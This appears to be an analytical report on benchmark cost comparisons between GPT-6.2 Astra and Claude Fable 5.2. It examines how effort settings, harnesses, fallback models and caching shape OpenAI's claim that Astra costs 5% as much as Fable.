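On nine tasks, a fallback model did at least part of the work in place of Fable 5.2, and the leaderboard's figures for Fable leave those tasks out. A service usually switches models because a safety filter has blocked a request or because the requested model is overloaded. A safety filter is the more likely cause here, since a tester can rerun a task after an overload. Also, 31 of the 122 public tasks are in health, medicine or the life sciences, where a filter for dangerous biology could block harmless work by mistake. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI's note, as Newsroom America reports it, gives no reason for the fallback.

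Testers treat fallback in different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the previous Fable as "max with fallback", so it apparently counted whatever answer came back.

A short calculation shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose the benchmark has N tasks and Fable's average on the N − 9 that count is s. If Fable got full credit on the missing nine, its total credit would be s(N − 9) + 9. Dividing by N gives a new average of

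s + 9(1 − s)/N

The nine tasks can therefore add at most 9(1 − s)/N. With 122 tasks and the estimated score of 72.8%, that is 9 × 0.272 / 122, or 2.0 points. With the estimated pass rate of 42.3%, it is 4.3 points. Both are smaller than Astra's 5.5-point lead.

| Fable's result on the nine tasks | Astra's lead in score | Astra's lead in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit on all nine | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |
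| Same average as on its other tasks | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| No credit on any | 10.9 points | 8.6 points |

Fable could overtake Astra only if it averaged below about 25% on the other 113 tasks, which is very unlikely for a model that is level with GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's own figures. The nine tasks could also reverse the result if the comparison used fewer than 95 tasks in total and the margins refer to pass rate, or fewer than 45 if they refer to score. If OpenAI used a larger private set, the nine tasks matter even less.

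The extreme cases are unlikely. If the fallback model was about as good as Opus 5.5, which scored 71.6%, counting its answers would have changed Fable's overall score by about a tenth of a point.

This assumes that Astra's result covers all 122 tasks. If OpenAI removed the same nine tasks from Astra's result to keep the comparison even, both models' results on those tasks are unknown, and the lead is a little less secure. Fable would then have to beat Astra by an average of 69 points on the nine tasks to tie overall, which is possible but seems very unlikely for two models this close.

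GPT-6 Astra's implied lead over Fable 5.2, however, is only 0.3 points, and Fable would erase it by doing slightly better on the nine tasks than on the rest.

It's unclear whether the leaderboard also left out the cost of the nine tasks, but this can't have made Astra look much cheaper than it was. If OpenAI compared average costs per task and Fable's average covers 113 tasks, including the missing nine would lower that average by only 7% even if they were free. Astra's cost would then rise from 5% of Fable's to 5.4%. If the nine tasks cost more than the others on average, Astra's true figure would be below 5%.

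The opposite mistake would be to remove the nine tasks from Fable's score but leave their cost in its bill. That would make Fable look worse, but the nine tasks would make up half the bill only if each cost about 12.6 times as much as the average remaining task. So the missing tasks explain very little of the twentyfold gap, however the leaderboard handled their cost.

### How much the harness can change

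A harness runs the model in a loop. It assembles each request, sends it to the model, carries out the action the model returns, and adds the result to the record. It also controls how much of the record is resent, when the record is condensed, and whether a second agent handles part of the job. On Agents' Last Exam, it also has to show the model what is on the screen. All of these choices affect the cost, and some also affect whether the model succeeds.

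GPT-6 Astra's results on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, are a striking example. The benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar environments, where it has to explore, work out the goal for itself and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model:

| Harness | What it carries over between requests | Effort setting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
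| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | Max | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | High | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The second harness lets the model reuse earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. The effort settings also differ. The lower setting may explain some of the $7,000 saving, but it is very unlikely to explain the 37-point improvement in score, because less reasoning rarely makes a model better.

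If a harness discarded Fable 5.2's reasoning between steps, the model could repeat work too, which would raise its cost, and its score might also fall.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect on Agents' Last Exam itself by running the same model in several harnesses. The table shows each harness's total cost and tokens across the three tiers, with a few tasks counted twice because they belong to more than one tier. Cursor and Droid are commercial programming agents, OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent framework, and ALE-Claw is the benchmark team's stripped-down version of OpenClaw.

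| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Total cost | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% | $570 | 1,693 million |
| GPT-5.5 | ALE-Claw | 23.0% | $326 | 351 million |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 21.1% | $477 | 505 million |
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 20.7% | $180 | 159 million |
| GPT-5.5 | Droid | 19.1% | $251 | 251 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 20.4% | $2,012 | 459 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ALE-Claw | 18.4% | $1,164 | 1,373 million |
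| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenClaw | 15.1% | $1,728 | 847 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 13.2% | $1,928 | 496 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 22.0% | $2,402 | 917 million |

GPT-5.5 cost 3.2 times as much in Codex as in Cursor but completed only slightly more tasks. Opus 4.7 completed about a third fewer tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in Cursor, at nearly the same cost. A company's own harness doesn't always show its model at its best, even though it is the natural choice for a fair test.

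Token counts are a poor guide to cost in these results. Opus 4.7 used three times as many tokens in ALE-Claw as in Cursor but cost 42% less there, most likely because of caching. Fable 5 used about half as many tokens in Claude Code as GPT-5.5 did in Codex but cost 4.2 times as much. List prices may explain part of that difference, because these older models were not priced equally, as Astra and Fable 5.2 are now.

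Much of the money also went on failed tasks. Fable 5's runs on the 38 hardest tasks cost $840, more than a third of its total, and completed none of them in full. GPT-5.5 in Codex also completed none, but its runs cost $170. A benchmark with many tasks beyond a model's ability will therefore exaggerate the cost of a model that keeps working compared with one that stops early. The gap may be smaller on work that both models can finish, since Fable 5 cost 3.9 times as much as GPT-5.5 on the easiest tier and 4.9 times as much on the hardest.

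Models with similar results had already differed widely in cost on this benchmark. In June, Fable 5 in Claude Code cost more than 13 times as much as GPT-5.5 in Cursor for a pass rate only 1.3 points higher. OpenAI could have made a claim much like its November one then, by choosing the cheapest harness for its own model.

The harness affected cost most in a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, on tasks that run on Linux. The test cost $103 with the ForgeCode harness and 4.6 times as much, $474, with the Hermes harness, for nearly the same pass rate (13.3% and 13.2%).

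A bad harness could therefore account for much of the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, but probably not all of it. Suppose Fable's harness was as wasteful for it as Hermes was for Sonnet, and a better one would have cut its bill by the same factor of 4.6 without lowering its score. Astra would then have cost 23% as much as Fable instead of 5%, which would still be a large saving. This estimate leaves out whatever Fable could have saved at a lower effort setting.

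## How effort settings change the cost ratio

Fable 5.2's effort setting can change its cost almost sevenfold. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, the model averaged $6.72 per task at High and $44.70 at Max, apparently for about the same score. If OpenAI's comparison used Fable at Max, that setting alone could explain a large part of the twentyfold cost gap.

### What the setting changes

Fable has had five effort settings since its first public version: Low, Medium, High, Xhigh and Max. The newsletter Critical Insights describes Low as a fast, shallow pass, and Max as a mode in which the model plans and checks its own work. Because an agent checks its work by taking actions such as running a test or opening another file, a higher setting usually means more steps as well as more reasoning within each step.

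The effort setting and the prompt both affect how much the model reasons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the first Fable. An easy task may cost nearly the same at High as at Low, so the cost ratio between two settings depends on the tasks.

Cost can rise much faster than score because extra effort costs money on every task but changes the result on only a few. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 tasks at High effort, could complete another 10 at a higher setting, and can't complete the other 45 at any setting. If the higher setting triples the cost of each task, the total bill triples and the model completes at most 10 more tasks.

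Long jobs also involve more rereading. If each of k steps adds m tokens to the record, and the harness resends the whole record each time, the model rereads this many tokens in total:

m × k(k − 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model rereads 225,000 tokens over ten steps and 3.9 million over forty, about 17 times as many. At Fable's cached price, this rereading costs 4.5 cents for ten steps and 78 cents for forty. If the cache fails, it costs $1.80 and $31.20. A harness that condenses the record slows this growth.

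### Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0 asks an agent to change a real open-source codebase and grades whether the result is good enough to merge. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says that more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" requirement; otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the items on a marking scheme. Costs are calculated at list prices, including public discounts.

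Some requirements test thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one piece of code and the same bug exists in a related piece, the agent must fix both. Extra checking should help with these requirements.

The table's figures come from Anthropic's system card, the company's technical report on the new models. The costs for Fable at High and for Opus 5.5 are system-card figures that Franzen reported. The last column divides cost by score to give the cost per full task's worth of credit.

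| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, High | About 45% (estimate) | $6.72 | About $15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 | $29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Max | 45.7% | $44.70 | $98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Max | About 45% (estimate) | $12.82 | About $28 |

The two estimates come from Franzen's report that Opus 5.5 at Max and Fable at High had nearly identical scores. Cognition lists 45.5% as Opus 5.5's best result at any setting, so neither score can be much higher than that. They could be somewhat lower, since Opus doesn't always score highest at Max. Opus did best at Medium on the previous version of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results.

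Moving Fable from High to Xhigh adds $7.47 to the cost per task and raises the score by about four points, or roughly $200 for each additional task's worth of credit. That could be worth paying to fix a bug that would otherwise take an engineer a day, but wasteful for routine edits. Moving from Xhigh to Max adds another $30.51 per task and lowers the score by 3.4 points.

Some of that fall may be chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version's main set as 100 tasks with five attempts at each. If Anthropic tested Fable on a similar scale, and scores on a given task typically vary by 30 points between attempts, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about two points. A 3.4-point fall would then be suggestive but not conclusive. But extra work can also lower scores on this test, because an agent that keeps editing has more chances to break a blocking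 requirement and lose all credit for the task.

Whether Fable or Opus is cheaper also depends on the effort setting. With both at Max, Fable costs 3.5 times as much as Opus for about the same score. But Fable at High costs about half as much as Opus at Max, even though Fable's list prices for input and output are twice as high.

This fits Anthropic's advice to developers to use Opus 5.5 at Medium for most tasks and to consider a bigger model before turning a smaller one up to Max, as summarised in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz still uses Opus at Max for editing, and thinks choosing settings carefully matters mainly for people who use a lot of tokens.

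### Astra and Sol on the same test

Cognition reported that GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 42.8% at its best setting. For the November models, OpenAI made a relative claim that Sol came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra at about one-fifth of the cost. Neither Newsroom America nor Rojas gives the scores or settings behind that claim.

*GPT-6.2 Astra & Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 42.8%. Cognition published the same figure for GPT-6 Astra three weeks before the new model's release, so Aleinikov probably carried it over. The new model's score may still be close to that, since Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its own coding index. If so, Astra and Sol both score in the low 40s, several points below Fable's best result.

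A claim of nearly the same score for a fifth of the cost can mislead if the more expensive model was running at a wasteful setting. Fable at High gets about the same score as Fable at Max for 15% of the cost. If those two results were listed under different model names, one model would look far more efficient than the other.

The comparison between Sol and Astra could have the same problem. If OpenAI ran Astra at Max, a lower setting might have matched Sol's score for much less than five times Sol's cost. Sol would probably still be cheaper, though, because its prices are a quarter of Astra's. Astra would cost less only if it matched Sol's score with less than a quarter of the tokens Sol used.

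### Twelve drawings of a pelican

OpenAI's models show the same effect in a test by the programmer Simon Willison, who asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The model writes the picture as code, so nearly all of the cost comes from output tokens. Willison gives the cost of each drawing at three effort settings. Dividing that cost by the model's output price gives the approximate number of output tokens, shown in brackets.

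| Model | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37¢ (3,700) | 33.85¢ (6,800) | 63.21¢ (12,600) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55¢ (2,900) | 17.70¢ (4,400) | 88.71¢ (22,200) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.66¢ (3,700) | 5.39¢ (5,400) | 13.48¢ (13,500) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41¢ (2,400) | 6.74¢ (6,700) | 13.69¢ (13,700) |

GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 37% less than GPT-6 Astra's at High effort and 48% less at Xhigh, but 40% more at Max. The new model used about 75% more tokens at Max, and the 20% price cut offset only part of that increase.

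GPT-6.2 Sol's cost relative to GPT-6.2 Astra's also depends on the setting. The drawing from Sol cost 21% as much as the one from Astra at High, 38% at Xhigh and 15% at Max. Sol at Max cost slightly more than Astra at High.

These results come from one prompt, with one drawing shown for each setting, so a second attempt could give quite different numbers. The drawings have no scores, but all twelve show a recognisable pelican and bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's Max drawing is the most detailed, with layered feathers and a trailing red scarf, and it cost five times as much as its Xhigh drawing.

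The test shows that an effort setting's name doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work. Max used 12,600 tokens on one version of Astra and 22,200 on the next, so there is little reason to expect Astra's Max to match Fable's.

### Comparing models at equal score or equal cost

A fair comparison uses every setting of both models:

1. Run both models on the same tasks at each effort setting, and record the average score and cost.
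2. Plot score against cost, with one line per model. A logarithmic cost axis helps when the most expensive setting costs many times as much as the cheapest.
3. Ignore any setting that costs more than another setting of the same model without scoring higher. On FrontierCode 2.0, this rules out Fable at Max.
4. Pick a score and compare what each model costs to reach it, or pick a budget and compare the scores.

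For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published four charts that showed each model as a curve from Low to Max effort, according to claudefa.st, a guide to Claude. It also published a table that is easier to quote but gives only each model's score at its best published setting, without the cost.

Two models will rarely have exactly the same cost or score, so step 4 usually means estimating a point between two settings. If one setting costs c₁ and scores s₁, and the next costs c₂ and scores s₂, the estimated score at a budget of c is:

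s = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × (c − c₁) ÷ (c₂ − c₁)

A buyer can achieve this result on average by randomly splitting tasks between the two settings. For example, Opus 5.5 at Max costs $12.82 on FrontierCode 2.0. A buyer would spend the same amount by running 82% of tasks on Fable at Xhigh and the rest at High. If Fable's score at High is taken as 45.5%, this mix would score an estimated 48.4%, about three points above Opus.

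The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the method, even with the same two models and the same benchmark.

| Method | Fable 5.2 compared with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| About the same score (Fable at High, Opus at Max) | Costs 48% less |
| Same cost, $12.82 per task | Scores about 3 points higher |
| Both at Max | Costs 3.5 times as much for about the same score |
| Each at its best setting | Scores 3.6 points higher |

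Even the equal-score result may make Fable look cheaper relative to Opus than it is. A fair test would use the cheapest Opus setting that reaches the target score. That could cost well under $12.82 if Opus scores highest at a setting below Max, as it did on the previous version.

Comparing costs at equal score makes sense when a job has a clear standard to meet, such as code that passes review. Comparing scores at equal cost suits a fixed budget. Comparing each model's best score, as Cognition's main table for FrontierCode 2.0 does, is reasonable when failure would cost far more than the model does, or when the aim is to find out what a model can do. But this method ignores cost, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be a little too high.

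Running every model at Max is simple and leaves the tester less room to favour one. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that runs all models at Max in the same harness, on tasks that can run for up to 20 hours. This is a sensible way to test the limits of ability, but the resulting costs are a poor guide to what a careful buyer would pay.

Some published tables compare models at different effort settings. For example, Anthropic's product page compares Fable 5.2 at Xhigh on FrontierCode 2.0 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium, which scored 41.1%. Carbon might do better at a higher setting.

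A small difference in score can also come with a large difference in cost. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that Cognition's coding model SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. Because the scores are nearly equal, this is close to a fair comparison of cost. The paper also reports that SWE-2 came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. This is weaker evidence of efficiency, because the last few points can be very expensive. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2's cost doubled for a gain of about four points.

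### What this means for the 5% figure

In OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam, the models differed in both score and cost. Fable's costs on FrontierCode 2.0 give a rough idea of how much its effort setting could change the cost ratio. The table assumes that the testers ran Fable at Max on Agents' Last Exam and that lowering the setting reduces its costs by the same proportions on both benchmarks.

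| Fable 5.2's setting | Fable's cost relative to Astra's | Astra's cost as a share of Fable's |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 20 times | 5% |
| Xhigh | 6.3 times | 16% |
| High | 3.0 times | 33% |

If Fable lost little of its score at High, as seems to have happened on FrontierCode 2.0, a fairer figure would be about 33%. If the testers already ran Fable at High, the 5% figure still holds, unless Medium or Low would have done about as well.

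Comparing the models at equal scores could also make Astra look cheaper. Astra finished 5.5 points ahead, so it might match Fable's score at a lower effort setting. If that halved Astra's cost, it would fall from 33% of Fable's cost to about 16%, or from 5% to 2.5% if Fable's original setting was already sensible.

The harness could also have widened the gap. A better harness produced a 4.6-fold saving for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a lower effort setting produced a saving of up to 6.7-fold for Fable. Multiplied together, these come to about 31-fold, more than enough to close a twentyfold gap. But both are extreme cases, and the savings probably overlap, because a wasteful harness wastes the most when the model takes many steps.

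Astra is probably still cheaper than Fable on Agents' Last Exam when both run at sensible effort settings. If the testers ran Fable at Max, the cost gap at sensible settings is more likely to be threefold to sixfold than twentyfold.

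## What other tests show about the two models' costs

In outside tests, Astra's cost per task ranges from roughly 12% to 165% of Fable 5.2's, and no test that ran both models at matching settings came close to OpenAI's 5% figure. Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and from *Finance Agent* and *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), two leaderboards by Vals AI, another company that tests AI models. The table also includes OpenAI's comparison and an Intelligence Index row based on an estimate of Astra's cost. The last two columns give Astra's cost as a percentage of Fable's.

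| Test | Tester | Effort setting | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Per task | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal) | Artificial Analysis | Both Max | 15.0%, $6.35 | 7.2%, $39.84 | 16% | 8% |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal) | Artificial Analysis | Both Medium | 8.1%, $2.49 | 6.4%, $9.67 | 26% | 20% |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 (legal) | Vals AI | Unclear | 16.25%, $7.33 | 5.00%, $19.37 | 38% | 12% |
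| Finance Agent v2.1 | Vals AI | Unclear | 60.75%, $7.98 | 69.47%, $4.83 | 165% | 189% |
| Intelligence Index v5 (mixed) | Artificial Analysis | Both Max | 62, about $3.30 (estimate) | 65, $26.54 | About 12% | Not applicable |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional) | OpenAI, probably with leaderboard results for Fable | Unclear | 5.5 points higher | | 5% | 4.4% if the points are pass rate |

### Legal assignments on Harvey LAB-AA

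OpenAI accurately reported Artificial Analysis's results on legal work. With both models at Max, Astra had more than double Fable's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 at about a sixth of the cost. One firm ran both models on the same tasks, so this is a much better comparison than the one on Agents' Last Exam.

The test has 120 private tasks, five from each of 24 areas of legal practice. In a public example, the agent gets an internal memo and the contracts of a company that is up for sale. It has to find every clause that a change of owner would trigger and write a report for the deal team.

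Three language models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) judge each document against a list of criteria. A judge passes the document only if it meets every criterion, and the task's score is the share of judges that pass it. A separate check compares the document with its sources, and a single material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader about something important, reduces the task's score to zero. Two of the judges are made by the companies being compared, so Artificial Analysis checked whether they favoured their own makers' models and found very little sign of it.

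| Model and setting | Pass rate | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | $2.49 | $31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, High | 13.3% | 92.5% | 0.03 | $3.86 | $29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Xhigh | 12.8% | 92.7% | 0.03 | $4.31 | $34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Max | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 | $42 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Max | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 | $17 |
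| GPT-6 Astra, Max | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 | $159 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Medium | 6.4% | 89.3% | 0.56 | $9.67 | $151 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Max | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 | $553 |

At Max, Astra costs $42 per solved task ($6.35 ÷ 0.150) and Fable costs $553 ($39.84 ÷ 0.072), so Astra costs about one-thirteenth as much.

That ratio is less certain than the cost per task. Fable's pass rate amounts to fewer than nine of the 120 tasks. If Fable had passed 12, its cost per solved task would fall to $398 and the ratio would rise from 8% to 11%.

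The cost ratio also depends on whether a buyer needs a document to meet every criterion. Both models meet more than 90% of the criteria, but the small difference between them grows when a document has to meet all of them. If each task had 30 criteria and a model's failures were independent of each other, a model that meets 93.8% of criteria would pass 15% of tasks (0.938³⁰), and one that meets 91.0% would pass 6%. For a lawyer who would correct a nearly complete draft anyway, the cost per task is the better measure, and it makes Astra about six times cheaper rather than thirteen.

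The check for hallucinations probably lowered Fable's pass rate. If its 0.75 material errors per task were scattered at random, only about 47% of its documents would contain none, and the check could have halved its pass rate. The check is still reasonable, because an invented clause can do more harm than a missing one, and hallucinations were a primary factor in which documents legal professionals preferred in Harvey's studies.

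Fable's effort setting affects the cost ratio more than anything in the scoring does. Raising it from Medium to Max quadruples Fable's cost and adds 0.8 points to its score, about one task in 120. With both models at Medium, Astra costs 26% as much as Fable, not 16%. At the settings with the lowest cost per solved task in the table (High for Astra, Medium for Fable), Astra costs 19% as much as Fable per solved task.

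Fable's results here include answers from the fallback model, but its results on Agents' Last Exam leave out nine tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, it explained that Anthropic's default setup sends requests flagged for safety to an Opus model, which wrote about 4% of the output on the Intelligence Index. This makes it even more likely that the nine tasks are missing because of a safety filter.

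### Vals AI's run of the same legal test

Vals AI also tested both models on 120 private tasks from Harvey. Astra passed 16.25% and Fable 5.00%, a larger lead for Astra than on LAB-AA. But Astra cost 38% as much as Fable per task, more than double the percentage on LAB-AA at Max.

Vals AI warns that its results aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's. It uses Harvey's own harness with some fixes, has only two judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and scores answers only on the criteria, with no separate hallucination check. Fable still passes few tasks in both tests, so that check can't be the whole reason for its low pass rate on LAB-AA.

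The check seems to help Astra against other companies' models. Astra at Max ranks second on LAB-AA, behind only a version of Astra that OpenAI built for legal work, but twelfth at Vals AI. Meta's small Muse Ember passed 25% of Vals AI's tasks at 12 cents each, less than a sixtieth of Astra's cost. A law firm that has people to check every fact might therefore find both Astra and Fable poor value.

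The cost ratio differs between the two tests mostly because Fable cost $19.37 per task at Vals AI and $39.84 on LAB-AA at Max, while Astra's cost hardly changed ($7.33 and $6.35). Vals AI may have run Fable at a setting below Max, since $19.37 falls between Fable's Medium and Max costs on LAB-AA. Alternatively, the Vals AI harness may suit Fable better.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, did much worse in Vals AI's test. It cost $25.46 per task, 31% more than Fable 5.2, and passed 7.08%. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 71% less. Astra's cost advantage over Fable is therefore new on this test, whereas on Agents' Last Exam OpenAI's September model was apparently already about six times cheaper than Fable.

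Astra was slower, though. It averaged 50 minutes per task and Fable 33.

### Financial research, where Fable is cheaper

Vals AI's Finance Agent test, which covers the core research tasks of a financial analyst, reverses the result. Fable 5.2 ranks first with 69.47% at $4.83 per task, and Astra ranks 27th with 60.75% at $7.98. Astra costs 65% more per attempt and 89% more per correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Time per task |
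|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 518,000 | 3 min 28 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 1,840,000 | 33 min 00 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.43% | $7.82 | 602,000 | 20 min 29 s |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 858,000 | 37 min 38 s |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 58.91% | $2.06 | 823,000 | 21 min 58 s |

Astra costs more than Fable entirely because it uses 66% more tokens. Cost divided by tokens used is about $9.30 per million for both models.

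An average of $9.30 is very high for an agent. On Vals AI's legal test, the averages were $1.24 for Fable and $1.39 for Astra. The running time suggests that Fable got no cache discount on the finance test. Artificial Analysis measured Fable's output speed at 103 tokens per second. At that speed, Fable would produce about 21,000 output tokens in 3 minutes 28 seconds, at a cost of 86 cents. The remaining 497,000 tokens would have cost $3.97, or $8.00 per million, which is Fable's full input price.

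Proper caching would probably make both models much cheaper to run, but there is no obvious reason it would make Astra cheaper than Fable. Astra used more tokens, and its cached input costs twice as much as Fable's.

On this test, GPT-6.2 Astra used 42% more tokens than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which cancelled out the price cut, and its accuracy rose by only a third of a point. OpenAI's claim about output tokens is about demanding tasks, and this test may not be demanding enough to check it. Inkling 2 Small, a cheap model from Thinking Machines, scored 67.54% at 18 cents per task, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't help much on these questions.

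It isn't clear which effort settings Vals AI used. Fable finished in about a tenth of the time Opus 5.5 took, so it may have run at a low setting. If so, the test shows how little Fable can cost when it does no more work than a task needs, and Astra might also do better at a lower setting.

### The Intelligence Index, and Fable's $26.54 per task

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's 57, or at about 62.

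Fable's lead is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a weighted average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task, the highest cost among 73 comparable models. Reports in September had put Fable 5.1 at only $3.76 per task, which would make the new model seven times as expensive as the old one. But the two figures almost certainly come from different versions of the index, and Fable 5.1's cost rose with each version:

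| Version of the index | Fable 5.1's score | Fable 5.1's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| In use on 1 September | 66 | $3.76 |
| Version 4.3 | 53 | $7.63 |
| Version 5 (from 27 October) | 50 | $10.85 |

Version 5 added two agentic tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and a set of 70 scientific research tasks, and dropped three older tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new tests involve longer jobs, which cost more, so $26.54 and $3.76 are not comparable.

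The fair comparison is with Artificial Analysis's figures for Fable 5.1 on version 5. The $10.85 is apparently for Xhigh, Fable 5.1's best setting, and its most expensive setting costs about $13. Fable 5.2 at Max costs about twice that, even though its prices are 20% lower, and scores 15 points more.

Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at Max at $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task, which is 24% of Fable 5.2's cost and less than half its time. Over the whole index, GPT-6 Astra produced 54.3 million output tokens and Fable 5.2 produced 275 million, about five times as many.

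GPT-6.2 Astra's cost on the index can be estimated from GPT-6.2 Sol's. Artificial Analysis puts Sol's cost at about 94 cents per task, roughly 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. On LAB-AA and Vals AI's two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cost between 3.3 and 3.9 times as much as Sol. If the same holds for the index, GPT-6.2 Astra costs roughly $3.00 to $3.70 per task, or 11% to 14% of Fable's cost. The ratio varies with the task, so the estimate could be well off, but GPT-6.2 Astra would have to cost only $1.33 per task to reach 5% of Fable's cost.

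Caching could also change these figures a lot. Fable read 28.3 billion input tokens over the index, about 100 for each token it wrote. If 5% of that input had missed the cache, that 5% would have cost $11,300, slightly more than all of Fable's output, which cost $11,000 at list price.

Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models make up most of the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and price. The only other companies with models on it are Anthropic and Meta. The model with the highest score is always on the frontier, however much it costs, so Fable's place there doesn't show that it is good value.

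OpenAI's results are weaker on the firm's separate Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Astra only matches GPT-6 Astra, and Sol scores 3 points below GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it more often leaves key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Several settings of both models are still on the cost frontier, so a programmer may get code of the same quality, but probably not better, for less money.

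### Office projects and GDPx

Fable clearly does better work than Astra on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated projects, which each last several weeks and together involve thousands of files. Graders check each spreadsheet, slide deck or memo against a list of requirements, then compare its analysis and presentation with another model's. The results are combined into an Elo rating, as used in chess.

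Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks Fable 5.2 at Max third, with a rating of 1781, behind two cheaper Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, where the lowest rating is 1653. Artificial Analysis must have run GPT-6.2 Astra on it, because AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, so Astra's rating is presumably 1653 or lower at every setting. Fable's rating is higher than that even at High, where it is 1676.

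The firm charts each model's cost on AA-Briefcase but does not list the figures, so the table cannot include an exact ratio. At Max, Fable is very probably more expensive than Astra, given its cost on the index as a whole. But Astra may be unable to produce a polished report at any setting, in which case the cost ratio would not matter to a buyer who needs one.

Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported these scores in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) and called Fable "smart but expensive". They found OpenAI's models along the whole cost frontier except at the very cheap end, where DeepSeek has a place. So for any result that Fable achieved, an OpenAI model did at least as well for no more money.

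Safety filters lowered both models' totals on GDPx by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. The filters may also have lowered the average costs by ending those tasks early.

### Earlier Claude models

Claude models often cost more per task before November too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 scored highest on AA-Briefcase but cost more than $31 per task. GPT-5.5 cost $3.68, or about 12% as much.

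The gap was smaller in the next generation. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both at Max, the same score of 53 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. Astra cost $3.26 per task, 43% of Fable's $7.63. This is the best comparison of the two product lines because the scores were equal and the tasks covered many kinds of work.

Fable's ranking on legal work changed more than its cost did. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 led the first version of LAB-AA in July with a pass rate of 14.2%, at about $18.90 per task, and was already the most expensive model the firm had run on that test. The new version has different tasks and adds the hallucination check, so the fall to 7.2% doesn't mean Fable got worse at legal work.

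### How unusual 5% is

The 5% figure is extreme. The lowest ratio an outside tester measured with both models at the same setting is 16%, and on financial research Astra costs more than Fable. OpenAI's announcement compared the two models' costs on two tests, which have the two lowest measured ratios in the table. Product launches normally feature favorable results, so buyers should expect a smaller saving on other work.

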